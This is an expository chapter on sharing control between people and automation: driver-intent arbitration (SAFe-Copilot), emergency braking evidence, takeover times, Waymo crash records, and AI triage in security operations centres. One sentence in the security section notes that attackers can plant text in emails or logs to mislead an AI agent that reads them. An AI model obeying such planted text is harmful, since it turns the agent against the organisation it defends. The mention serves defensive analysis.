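A motor or a safety constraint works with angles and forces, so it can oppose a driver's movement without representing the reason for it. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025), from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, presents a system designed to take that reason into account. The paper argues that averaging two paths can defeat the purpose of both, as happened with the robot arm and the vase. The system instead compares the driver's plan and the automation's plan as descriptions, then converts the result into a path.

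The software first translates measurements into words. It labels the automation's planned path "stop", "slow down", "drive forward" or "turn", depending on how far the path extends forward and sideways. It describes the driver's use of the pedals on a five-step scale from "not applied" to "maximum", and the steering as left, right or neutral. It can also describe where the driver is looking and whether the driver seems attentive.

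A vision-language model, OpenAI's o3, then receives this description and three images from the front camera, taken half a second apart. The prompt instructs it to describe the scene, infer what the driver is probably trying to do, and choose the driver's plan, the automation's plan or a combination of the two. Ordinary planning software carries out the chosen plan.

In one example, the automation plans to continue at 20 mph, but the driver brakes hard and glances left. The camera shows a fire engine approaching with its lights on, and the model infers that the driver is giving way to it. In another, someone has opened a car door into the lane, and the driver steers left across a solid yellow line as oncoming traffic approaches. The model combines the two plans and treats crossing the line as a manoeuvre that should end once the car can safely return to its lane. When the sun blinds the camera,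 the system defers to the driver.

The system can act whenever the driver intervenes, or it can request human input. To decide when to request it, the system measures how much the automation's candidate paths differ from one another and how much its average path changes from one moment to the next. It makes the request when the combined measure passes a threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues first tested the choice between plans in 40 simulated scenarios. They scripted the human plans and varied how often the script was right. They compared the system with a rule that always follows the human and with a decision tree, a fixed series of yes-or-no rules written by a language model.

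| How often the scripted human was right | Correct choices: always follow the human | Correct choices: decision tree | Correct choices: SAFe-Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 59% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 59% | 93% |
| 25% | 25% | 62% | 90% |

SAFe-Copilot never rejected a correct human plan, but in the lower two rows of the table it accepted about 13% of the incorrect ones. The decision tree did badly because it applied rules such as "never cross a solid yellow line" even when crossing was safe.

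The human plans were scripted, so these results don't show how live drivers would respond. A live driver might hesitate, resist the steering or change plans when the car does something unexpected, or become careless from trusting the system to catch mistakes. The paper also doesn't give the model's response time, which matters because a car at 35 mph travels 7.8 m in half a second.

The researchers also showed the 40 scenarios to 38 people in an online survey, with the same three images and description that the model received. Participants agreed with the system's choice in 92% of cases. When asked what they would have decided in its place, they gave the same choice in 77% of answers, rated the system's choice as better than their own in 9%, and called it unacceptable in 5%. The participants were young, with an average of 3.3 years' driving experience, and could think about each scene without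 having to drive. The survey is therefore stronger evidence of the system's good judgement than of its usefulness in an emergency.

In the last test, the system asked for human input when the automation was uncertain. In 180 scenarios from Bench2Drive, a benchmark of difficult simulated situations, the collision rate fell from 46.1% with the automation alone to 38.9% with human input, or from 83 collisions to 70. The paper's figure of a 15.66% reduction is relative to the original rate. The average share of the route completed rose from 65.5% to 74.2%, and the overall score rose from 43.7 to 56.0.

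Most of the gains came in unusual situations, such as roadworks, where the automation tended to freeze or attempt a bad overtake. But only one of the systems compared had human input. The comparison doesn't include a version that simply followed the human whenever the automation was uncertain, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the language model's reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that more extensive experiments with people responding in real time are still needed.

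### Road users the car can't ask

A car can ask its driver for help, but it has to infer what other road users intend from how they move. Schwarting and colleagues represent each other road user as an ellipse around an expected position. The ellipse grows as the prediction becomes less certain further into the future, mostly forwards and backwards because vehicles usually stay in their lanes. The planner waited when it accounted for this uncertainty, but would merge in front of another car when the researchers left it out.

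This approach is cautious, but it ignores the clues that people give. Driggs-Campbell and Bajcsy found that drivers preparing to change lanes drifted towards the next lane, while those keeping their lane edged away from traffic. A following car could measure that drift even if the driver ahead never used the indicator. However, it would need a general model of drivers, and the one tried in the 2015 study failed.

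The other driver's next move also depends on what the car does. If the car moves slightly towards a gap, an attentive driver might slow down to make room, while a distracted one might not react. The response gives the car information that it could not get by waiting, but the first move must be small enough to be safe if the other driver doesn't respond.

### What automatic emergency braking has achieved

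Most of the evidence on driver prediction comes from simulators, but automatic emergency braking, the most widely deployed corrective system, has been studied on real roads. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS, 2025) combined manufacturers' records of which cars have the system with police reports from 16 US states. It found that cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer crashes in which they ran into the vehicle in front. The reduction was 46% for cars from model years 2015–2017 and 52% for those from 2021–2023.

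The study covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025), although Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes* reports that only about 2.1 million of the crashes entered the analysis. PARTS published a second study, on crashes with injuries, in November 2025, and MITRE summarizes its result as up to 60% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Both studies compared cars on the road and did not assign the equipment at random, so other differences between newer and older cars or their drivers could account for some of the effect, though those differences would have to be very large to explain a halving of crashes.

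The version designed to protect pedestrians and cyclists was much less effective, reducing single-vehicle frontal crashes with them by 9%. One likely reason is that a person can step into the road or change direction within the half second the car has to react, whereas the vehicle ahead is usually in view for some time and moves along the lane.

Emergency braking works without much knowledge of the driver's intent, because its designers could assume in advance that almost no driver wants to hit the car in front. The crash figures are strong evidence for last-moment braking, but they don't show that a car can safely judge a lane change or a swerve, where two drivers who make the same movement may want different things.

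The figures also leave out most of the problems caused by false alarms, since police records include a car's needless braking only if it leads to a crash. CarExpert's *Yes, this safety tech has really reduced car crashes* mentions reports of this "phantom" braking in some models.

Regulators have nevertheless begun to require the technology. Australia made it compulsory in new cars from March 2025. In the United States, a rule issued in May 2024 gave manufacturers until September 2029 to meet performance standards for it. But Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026) write in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* that litigation, further regulatory action and a freeze by the Trump administration have left it unclear when the rule will take effect and in what form.

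## Handing control back to a driver, and driving without one

Emergency braking takes control for a second or two and needs nothing from the driver. But a car that has driven itself for an hour and reaches roadworks it can't handle has to return control to a driver who may have been reading an email. Researchers call the driver's return to the controls a takeover, and they have spent more than a decade measuring how long it takes and how often it goes wrong. A car that never needs a takeover still depends on people in other ways.

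### What a takeover demands

Suppose a level 3 car, whose driver may look away until the car requests a takeover, is travelling at 120 km/h. It sounds an alarm seven seconds before it reaches a closed lane. The driver has to notice the alarm, look at the road, understand what is ahead, decide whether to brake or change lanes, and then do it.

These stages can overlap or happen out of order. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reports that the time people need to get their hands and feet into position hardly varies between situations, perhaps because the movement is close to a reflex. A driver may therefore be holding the wheel before understanding why. For this reason, the review measures takeover time up to the first deliberate input, which researchers usually define as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake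 pedal more than 10% of the way.

The car in the example covers 233 m in seven seconds. Braking hard, at 8 m/s², it needs about 69 m to stop. A driver who stays in the lane must start braking within the first 164 m, which leaves 4.9 seconds to notice, look, understand and decide.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The overall mean was 2.72 seconds, which would give the driver in the example about two seconds to spare. But the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45.

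That figure describes the spread between groups, but drivers within a group also differ. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers having a phone conversation in medium traffic took 3.70 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.97. If their times followed a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about one driver in nine would start braking too late to stop before the closed lane.

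Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments to see what makes people faster or slower. The two rows marked with an asterisk are based on five or fewer studies.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long warning instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
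| Watching or reading something hands-free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Alert with sound or vibration instead of a visual one alone* | −1.41 s |

Drivers take longer to take over when they are given more time, because they use it to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took 19.8 seconds on average. A slow takeover may therefore be careful, and a very fast one may be a panicked swerve. Zhang and colleagues conclude that engineers should give drivers more time, for example with sensors that detect problems further ahead, instead of trying to make them react faster. They would also ban handheld devices wherever an urgent takeover is possible.

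The effect of practice suggests that the published averages may be too optimistic. Most of the experiments tested each person several times, whereas an owner whose car rarely needs help may face the first takeover in months. Some experiments also left out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the experiments used simulators, where a driver who reacts late doesn't get hurt.

Records from real cars can show faster takeovers. Liang and colleagues calculate an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers reported. Those drivers were probably trained testers who were watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading an email would take over.

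### How much warning is enough

Many experiments give drivers seven seconds to take back control, a figure that goes back to a 2013 study by Gold and colleagues. But that study found that drivers given seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation around them. Recommendations from later experiments range from 5 to 15 seconds. If the request comes very early, a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm.

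Liang and colleagues suggest that the car should adjust the warning to the driver and the situation. They define a takeover buffer as the warning time minus the takeover time, and recommend keeping it small but positive. In the example, a driver who first brakes after six seconds has a buffer of one second, but the car is then 33 m from the closed lane and needs 69 m to stop. An earlier proposal by Marberger and colleagues is safer because it also subtracts the time needed to complete the manoeuvre.

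### Fewer chances to practise, and harder cases

Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly with industrial plants in mind. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest of the job to a person. That person then gets less practice, but must step in when something has gone wrong and the work is harder than usual. Bainbridge added that the most successful automation may require the most training, because its operators rarely get to practise.

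The evidence that people lose their skills when they rely on automation is weaker than the argument suggests. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, found few experiments, perhaps because a good one would need one group to give up the automation for a long time while another kept using it. Short-haul pilots, who land more often, flew better by hand in a simulator than long-haul pilots, but the two groups normally flew different aircraft. In a 1958 laboratory study, people who returned to the task of keeping a model plane level after one or two years were worse at first but recovered in about 15 minutes. Pilots can schedule training to regain their skills, but a driver who has to take over has only a few seconds.

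Long periods without trouble also change how people watch. In a study by Radlmayr and colleagues, drivers whose automation had always worked came closer to a collision when it needed help than drivers whose automation had failed half the time. The first group seems to have waited for the car to deal with the problem. In some experiments, though, drivers with a reason to keep watching noticed more of their surroundings than when driving by hand, probably because they had less to do.

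### Takeovers on real roads

Most automated cars that people own are level 2, so the driver must watch the road and step in when needed, even without a prompt. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration received reports of almost 400 crashes involving automated driving technologies between July 2021 and May 2022. Without mileage data, that count doesn't show whether the technology makes driving safer or more dangerous. Investigations of individual crashes reveal more about what goes wrong. In one of the first fatal crashes involving a partly automated car, the driver ignored several warnings to hold the wheel before the car drove into the side of a truck. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crash partly on the driver's overreliance on the automation.

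Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, studied the seconds around an ordinary takeover. They collected 16,446 video clips from 364 drivers, with matching records of the pedals, steering and automation. They then selected 6,206 takeovers in which the driver continued along the lane, excluding those made to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light.

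In about two-thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the automation switched off. The danger often kept growing after that, as measured by time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the lowest time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

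This is partly arithmetic. A car 30 m behind another and closing at 6 m/s has five seconds to collision. If the driver's braking takes a second to have any effect, the gap shrinks to 24 m and the time to four seconds, however well the driver reacts. The result therefore doesn't show that drivers perform worse than the automation they replace. But handover is a bad time for a car to stop checking for collisions, because among the takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

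Wang and Zhou also studied why drivers take over. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after a takeover, then used it to estimate how a person would have handled the approach before it. Takeovers were more likely when the automation had let the gap close faster, relative to the distance left, than the model predicted. Drivers apparently intervene when the car brakes later than they would have. But these drivers had equipped their cars with openpilot, an add-on driving system that also records data, and they may be more attentive than the average owner.

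### Whether sharing control avoids the problem

If long periods of watching make people bad at taking over, a designer could keep the driver steering all the time. De Winter and Abbink have debated this in front of their students for ten years. The 2022 paper sets out both sides, and Petermeijer then tries to settle the debate.

Abbink blames the problem on traded control, in which drivers have nothing to do until they must take over immediately. He recommends haptic shared control, because drivers can constantly feel what the automation is doing through forces on the steering wheel and can correct it without switching it off. In a simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all of those who had let the car drive went off it. The motorcyclist experiment by George and colleagues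 later supported the same conclusion.

De Winter replies that a complete failure just before a curve is very rare, and that the everyday benefits of sharing are small. In a study by Melman and colleagues, drivers were an average of 7.4 cm from the centre of the lane with haptic help and 8.7 cm without it. They also drove faster with the help, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which would raise the energy of a crash by about 15%. If the driver tries to change lanes while the software is steering to stay in the lane, the two push against each other. Drivers who find this annoying may switch the system off and lose whatever benefit it had.

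His strongest evidence comes from a simulator study of emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues. The software either steered around a pedestrian or, to imitate a fault, steered into oncoming traffic. De Winter assumes that real software would work in 99% of emergencies and uses the results to estimate the collisions in 1,000 of them:

| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| The automation alone | 10 |
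| Driver and automation, with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver and automation, with weak guidance | 228 |

On its own, the automation crashes only in the ten cases where it is faulty. Shared control prevents some of those crashes but causes more among the other 990 cases, because drivers hold the wheel still or turn it the wrong way.

Abbink would leave emergency systems out of the argument, since they act only when a driver can no longer cope. De Winter objects that this excludes the best counterexample. Abbink's argument is stronger, because a system that steers for one second doesn't leave the driver idle for an hour, so its success can't show that people are fit to take over after a long period of automated driving. But the collision figures are evidence against his broader claim that a driver and a machine together are safer than either alone.

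Petermeijer argues that the choice depends on how much warning the car can give. If it can predict its limits well in advance and stop safely by itself, traded control is better. Mercedes-Benz's first level 3 system, for example, worked only on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h and gave the driver ten seconds' notice. At that speed, the car covers 167 m in ten seconds and can brake to a stop in about 17 m. In a busier or less predictable setting, the automation may fail without notice, so the driver should already be steering.

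This rule is sensible but still a hypothesis. Petermeijer points out that there is little evidence that drivers with their hands on the wheel pay attention to the road. He and his colleagues compared the two arrangements on a test track, using the same software, which guided the car too close to a parked vehicle. The drivers preferred shared control, even though they had to push against the motor.

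### Deciding when to ask for a takeover

A car that trades control needs a rule for when to request a takeover. Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro (2021), in *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems*, treat this as a decision under uncertainty, much like the security tool's decision about whether to wake an analyst. The car repeatedly forecasts the road and the driver's state a few seconds ahead. It then scores each driving mode, d, by its average value over the possible futures:

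ψ(d) = Σ P(road, driver) × u(d, road, driver)

Here, P is the probability of a combination of road conditions and driver state, and u is how good the result would be in that mode in terms of safety, comfort and travel time. If the car will probably soon leave the conditions it was built for, it compares the scores for manual driving and for continuing by itself. If manual driving scores higher, it asks the driver to take over. Otherwise, it enters an emergency mode and stops in a safe place.

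The driver's state matters most in this calculation, and the car can only estimate it. In the paper's simulation, the car counts blinks. A high count has a probability of 0.7 if the driver is distracted and 0.1 if the driver is aware. On a clear road, an aware driver has a 15% chance of becoming distracted at each step, and a distracted one has a 95% chance of staying that way. Suppose the driver starts out aware and the next count is high. By Bayes' rule, the probability of distraction is

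0.15 × 0.7 ÷ (0.15 × 0.7 + 0.85 × 0.1) = 0.55

A second high count raises it to 0.91. In the simulation, the car hands over control with a warning at 0.55, but above 0.9 it sounds an emergency alarm and keeps driving.

The rule never compares a takeover with a safe stop. Suppose handing over is worth +10 if the driver is aware and −40 if the driver is distracted, continuing past the car's limits is worth −20, and stopping is worth −5. If p is the probability that the driver is distracted, a takeover is worth 10 − 50p on average. That is better than continuing when p is below 0.6, but better than stopping only when p is below 0.3. Between those two values, the rule would hand over control even though stopping is better. Scoring all three options would fix this.

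Ríos Insua and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated trips along a road with rocks and puddles. Whenever the car hit a rock, a distracted driver was in control. Crashes and skids became less frequent when they made the car slower to hand over control and quicker to take it back. They attribute the crashes to human error. However, the automation always detected rocks three spaces ahead and had a lower top speed than the driver, so it was very unlikely to hit one. The simulation is better evidence about the danger of handing control to a distracted person than about how well automation would do on a real road.

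They call the underlying problem a "fundamental dilemma". The car is most likely to request help when the road is dangerous, which is also when a distracted driver is most likely to make things worse. A car that can always stop safely by itself avoids this dilemma and may not need a driver at all.

### The crash record of cars with no driver

The best evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, which runs a taxi service in several US cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles.

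The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered the first 56.7 million of those miles. It sorted crashes into 11 types and compared Waymo's rate for each with a human rate based on police reports and state estimates of how far people drive. Human Progress, a website that summarizes the results, reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, and reductions of 92% for crashes with pedestrians, 82% for those with cyclists and 74% for side impacts.

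Waymo's more recent figures are similar. In March 2026, after more than 220 million miles, the company reported 707 fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to EVwire's *Waymo safety update 220 million miles 94 percent fewer crashes*. This implies about 155 such crashes, compared with about 862 expected at the human rate. The count includes crashes that were another driver's fault. Deaths are harder to compare because they are so rare that measuring a difference takes far more miles.

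The company has a stake in these results, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, published one in July 2026. Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) reports that the institute found Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes, and 91% fewer crashes into the back of other vehicles.

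Waymo had 76% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers in Phoenix and 71% fewer in Los Angeles, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. The difference may arise because police record minor crashes inconsistently from place to place. A human benchmark based on police reports leaves out many small collisions, so if a company's own crashes are more likely to be recorded, the comparison will make its cars look worse than they are.

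The Streetsblog article's objection, as its title suggests, is that the average human driver is too low a standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose such drivers account for 10% of the miles and crash five times as often as careful drivers. The average crash rate is then 1.4 times the careful drivers' rate. A car with 81% fewer crashes than average would still have 73% fewer than careful drivers, but a car with 35% fewer than average would have only 9% fewer. The objection therefore only slightly weakens the injury result, but it could remove most of the advantage in San Francisco.

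In 2022, Abbink doubted that cars would soon manage complex settings without human input, and Petermeijer thought busy city centres were too complex even for shared control. Waymo's miles in San Francisco suggest that both underestimated how quickly the technology would improve, although Petermeijer expected its limits to change. De Winter was more accurate about what automation could do. But Waymo succeeded by removing the need for a driver to take over, so its record doesn't show that ordinary owners can safely drive cars that still require it.

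### What people still supply

A passenger in a driverless taxi states their intent once, as a destination, and the car decides how to get there. The car has no driver whose steering it must interpret. The company makes other decisions in advance, such as which streets the cars may use and in what weather. It is easier to make these decisions well than to take over the driving well, because they don't have to be made in seconds.

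A driverless car may still need a person's help during a trip. A police officer may wave traffic onto the wrong side of the road, or a delivery van may block a lane with no sign of when it will leave. Companies have two ways to help a car that can't decide what to do. In remote driving, a person in an office steers and brakes over a video link. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or suggests a route, and the car continues to steer, brake and check for obstacles. Waymo relies on remote assistance for these situations.

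The difference between remote driving and remote assistance matters when the connection is slow. With a half-second delay, a car at 50 km/h travels 7 m before a remote driver can begin to react to a pedestrian. A remote assistant who takes half a second longer to say that a lane is closed does no harm, because the car itself is still watching for pedestrians. If the connection to the assistant fails, the car can still stop safely, though it may then be stuck.

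Remote assistance can fail when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The company later said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests had created a backlog. Some cars waited in the road for an answer, adding to the traffic jams, and Waymo suspended the service.

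Each request may have been reasonable for a single car with an assistant available, but the cars all sent their requests at the same time, for the same reason. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so they can handle 40 a minute. If 100 arrive every minute, 600 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next car will wait 15 minutes for advice on crossing a junction. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross more junctions without requesting help.

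## Dividing control in defending computer networks

Waymo's cars got stuck at dark traffic lights because too many requested help at once. Security staff face a similar backlog every working day because their monitoring tools raise more alerts than people can check, and most are false alarms. A security operations centre, the team and tools that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, therefore has to decide which alerts need a person and what the software may do about the rest.

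### The path of an alert

An alert about the server in the opening case, which sends data to an unknown address at night, can pass through five stages:

1. Detection: software compares records from computers, networks and accounts with known attack patterns and with normal activity, and raises an alert.
2. Triage: a junior analyst decides whether the alert is worth pursuing or can be closed as harmless.
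3. Investigation: a more experienced analyst works out how the attacker got in and which other machines they reached.
4. Containment: someone, or some software, disconnects the server, disables an account or blocks an address.
5. Recovery: staff remove whatever the attacker left behind, restore the data and put the server back to work.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes triage at a university's centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts for 14 months. To check one alert, an analyst looks up the outside address in databases of known threats and searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it. The analyst then finds out which device was using that internal address at the time, and who owns the device. Each search depends on the result of the last one. Analysts spend most of the time copying values between browser tabs, and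 only a small part of it judging whether the attack is real.

The first three stages mostly involve reading, so a mistaken search wastes a few minutes rather than stopping a business, as a mistaken disconnection can. But mistakes in triage can also have serious consequences, because if an analyst or a program closes a real alert as harmless, the later stages never happen.

### Ten attacks among a million events

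Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day and ten of them are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other 999,990, which is about 1,000 false alerts. The detector therefore raises about 1,010 alerts a day, and only about 1% of them point to malicious events.

If the software isolated a machine after every alert, it could cut off about 1,000 uncompromised machines a day. If analysts spent ten minutes reviewing each alert, they would need about 168 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Ten minutes is realistic. In the university study, the median time from opening an alert to closing it was 11.5 minutes, including interruptions, even with an AI assistant.

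The detector's problem is false alarms. It misses only one attack every ten days, so a better catch rate would hardly help. For half of its alerts to be real, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless event in 100,000, a hundredth of its current rate.

An AI agent can also screen the alerts first. In tests reported in *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognized 97.1% of real attacks and rejected 73.4% of false alarms. The paper gives 85–90% and 70–80% as typical figures for human analysts, but these come from general operational data, not the same test.

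Human reviewers also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which analysts recognize 90% of real attacks. When they review every alert, the share of harmless events that lead to action falls from 14.3% to 0.7%, which implies that they approve about 5% of false alarms. But the share of attacks that lead to action also falls, from 98.4% to 88.5%, because analysts mistakenly dismiss some of the real attacks they review.

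Putting these rates into the example gives a rough comparison of four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Attacks contained, out of 10 | Innocent machines isolated | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate after every alert | 9.9 | 1,000 | 0 |
| AI agent screens, then software isolates | 9.6 | 266 | 0 |
| Analysts review every alert | 8.9 | 50 | 168 |
| AI agent screens, then analysts review | 8.7 | 13 | 46 |

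Combining the agent with analysts takes about six shifts a day instead of 21 and isolates far fewer uncompromised machines, but misses one more attack a day than full automation. The table's figures also depend on the detector, the agent and the analysts making independent mistakes. In practice, an attack that looks harmless to one will often look harmless to the others, so the real losses could differ.

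Rare attacks also make some accuracy figures less impressive than they look. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested an AI triage system called AIDA on 1,247 alerts. AIDA sent 18.4% of them on for investigation, and 99.3% of those it dismissed were harmless, which leaves about seven attacks among roughly 1,018 dismissed alerts. In the example above, a program that dismissed every alert would score 99.0% on the same measure. AIDA's result is much better than that, because attacks were far more common in its test data, making up 18% of a 300-alert subset. A company would need to know how common attacks are among its own alerts to judge how good 99.3% is. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, so screening all 1,010 alerts in the example would cost about $110 a day.

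### How an attacker changes the problem

A person steering a robot arm towards a cup has no reason to hide their goal, but an attacker who has stolen an employee's password does, and can choose what the software will observe.

Suppose half of intruders' logins come from a country the account has never used before, but only 2% of employees' logins do. A login from a new country is then 25 times as likely from an intruder as from an employee. But an intruder can mislead software that relies on this clue by renting a computer in the employee's own city. The login then looks normal, as do 98% of employees' logins but only half of intruders', so applying Bayes' rule roughly halves the estimated odds that it came from an intruder.

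In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos called telling malicious activity from legitimate activity one of the hardest problems in the field. Attackers who use stolen passwords and ordinary administration tools blend in with normal work. Employees also now connect AI applications to their accounts, and those applications don't behave like a person at a keyboard, so legitimate activity looks increasingly unusual. The activity records may be incomplete or altered, since an attacker can try to delete them. An attacker can also plant text in an email or a log to mislead an AI agent that reads it.

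A robot arm has one user, but a security tool has to consider the intentions of at least three parties. Suppose an accountant's account downloads 10,000 files at midnight. The accountant may be preparing for an audit or planning to take the client list to a competitor. Someone else may be using the account to steal the files, or to encrypt them and demand a ransom. The company wants to protect its data without stopping an honest employee from meeting a deadline. Even when the company's wishes are clear, the right response depends on who is using the account and what they plan to do next. If an intruder also controls other machines, disabling one account may only warn them to switch to another.

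Many responses are also all-or-nothing. A security tool can't half-disable an account the way a robot can move an arm to a point halfway between the person's command and its own plan. The designer can only choose a smaller all-or-nothing action. Bugal's examples are blocking a suspicious program from spreading to other machines and blocking a user from opening new sessions. These restrictions leave most work running while an analyst investigates.

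Some attacks also finish before anyone can approve a response. In January 2003, the Slammer worm, a program that copied itself from one vulnerable computer to the next, at first doubled the number of infected machines about every 8.5 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it reached more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. An analyst who spent ten minutes reviewing the first alert would have been too late to prevent most of the infections. Slammer was exceptionally fast, whereas many intruders spend days or weeks inside a network. A company therefore can't set one waiting time for human approval that suits every attack, and its security tool may be unable to distinguish a fast attack from a slow one at first.

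### A car under attack

A self-driving car can also be attacked, and its controls can take intermediate settings. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes RAIL, a system that uses these settings to gradually take control away from the driving software when RAIL detects a possible intrusion.

RAIL gives each of three warning signs a score from 0 to 1:

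- s rises when the car's actual turn differs from its planned path, as it would if someone injected false steering commands;
- c rises when a collision is close;
- r rises when readings from the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, look abnormal.

It then combines them:

risk = 1 − (1 − 0.3s)(1 − 0.4c)(1 − 0.3r)

If s is 0.8, c is 0.5 and the lidar looks normal, the risk is 1 − 0.76 × 0.8, or about 0.39. When the risk is above 0.3, RAIL blends the driving software's command with a safer command from a "shield", which might correct the steering, add braking or limit the speed. The blend is the same weighted average used for robot arms, with the shield in place of the person, and the shield's share grows with the risk. A person can override the result at any time.

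The formula lets several weak signs add up to a strong one. But if the steering sign is at its maximum and the other two are at 0, the risk is exactly 0.3, which isn't above the threshold. With these weights, RAIL would not respond to tampered steering on an empty road until another sign also rose.

Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in a driving simulator against two attacks. One repeatedly altered the steering or acceleration by up to half its full range for five seconds. The other made the lidar detect a nonexistent obstacle four metres ahead. The table compares RAIL with HAIM, an earlier method in which a person mentors the driving software.

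| | Trips completed safely | Attacked trips with a human takeover | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| False commands: HAIM | 62% | 74% | 65% |
| False commands: RAIL | 68% | 37% | 34% |
| False obstacle: HAIM | 77% | 17% | 20% |
| False obstacle: RAIL | 80% | 3% | 11% |

When a car was receiving false commands, RAIL halved the need for a person to take over, which matters because drivers are often slow to do so. The paper defines a successful attack as one that ends in a collision or with the car off the road. For HAIM under false commands, the percentages of safe trips and successful attacks add up to 127%, so they can't be based on the same trips. Comparing the methods is therefore more informative than relying on any single figure.

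The test also favoured the defence. The attacker altered commands before they reached RAIL's safety layer, so RAIL could correct them, but an attacker who altered them afterwards would bypass it. Blending gives an attacker's command a share of control. If a false command adds 10 degrees of steering and the shield's command is to go straight, a 50% share leaves 5 degrees. The measure of success also does not account for needless braking, which an attacker who creates a false obstacle may be trying to cause.

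### Autonomy levels for security tools

Two recent scales adapt the levels of driving automation to security. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) classifies tools by how much an analyst takes part in the response. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) classifies tools by which tasks they can do alone: planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting weaknesses and fixing them.

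| Level | Mohsin and colleagues | Mayoral-Vilches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analysts do everything by hand | The person has no tools at all |
| 1 | AI ranks alerts or suggests actions | Tools carry out the person's commands |
| 2 | AI prepares a response but waits for approval of critical actions | AI suggests a plan, and the person carries it out |
| 3 | AI carries out defined responses while analysts supervise | AI plans, scans and exploits in defined situations |
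| 4 | AI runs the whole process, and analysts audit it | AI also handles fixes, still with human oversight |
| 5 | – | AI does everything in all conditions; no such system exists |

The first scale is more useful for dividing control over containment. A tool that isolates laptops by itself but needs approval before disconnecting the payment server is at level 3 for the laptops and level 2 for the server. The second scale mostly describes tools that test a company's defences by attacking them. Its author develops one of the tools he places at level 4.

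The scales classify simple automation differently. Mohsin and colleagues assign a high degree of autonomy to software that blocks a known malicious address without human involvement. Mayoral-Vilches would call this automation, not autonomy, because the software follows a fixed rule and can't adapt to situations its designers didn't foresee. The distinction matters because attackers look for such situations. He warns that a company that buys an automated tool labelled "autonomous" may reduce human oversight when it needs it most.

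Mohsin and colleagues also offer a formula for how much autonomy a tool should have, from 0 to 1:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the complexity of the task, R is its risk and T is the analysts' trust in the tool, each ranging from 0 to 1. The two λs are weights. Trust depends on how well the tool explains itself, how well it has performed and how certain it is.

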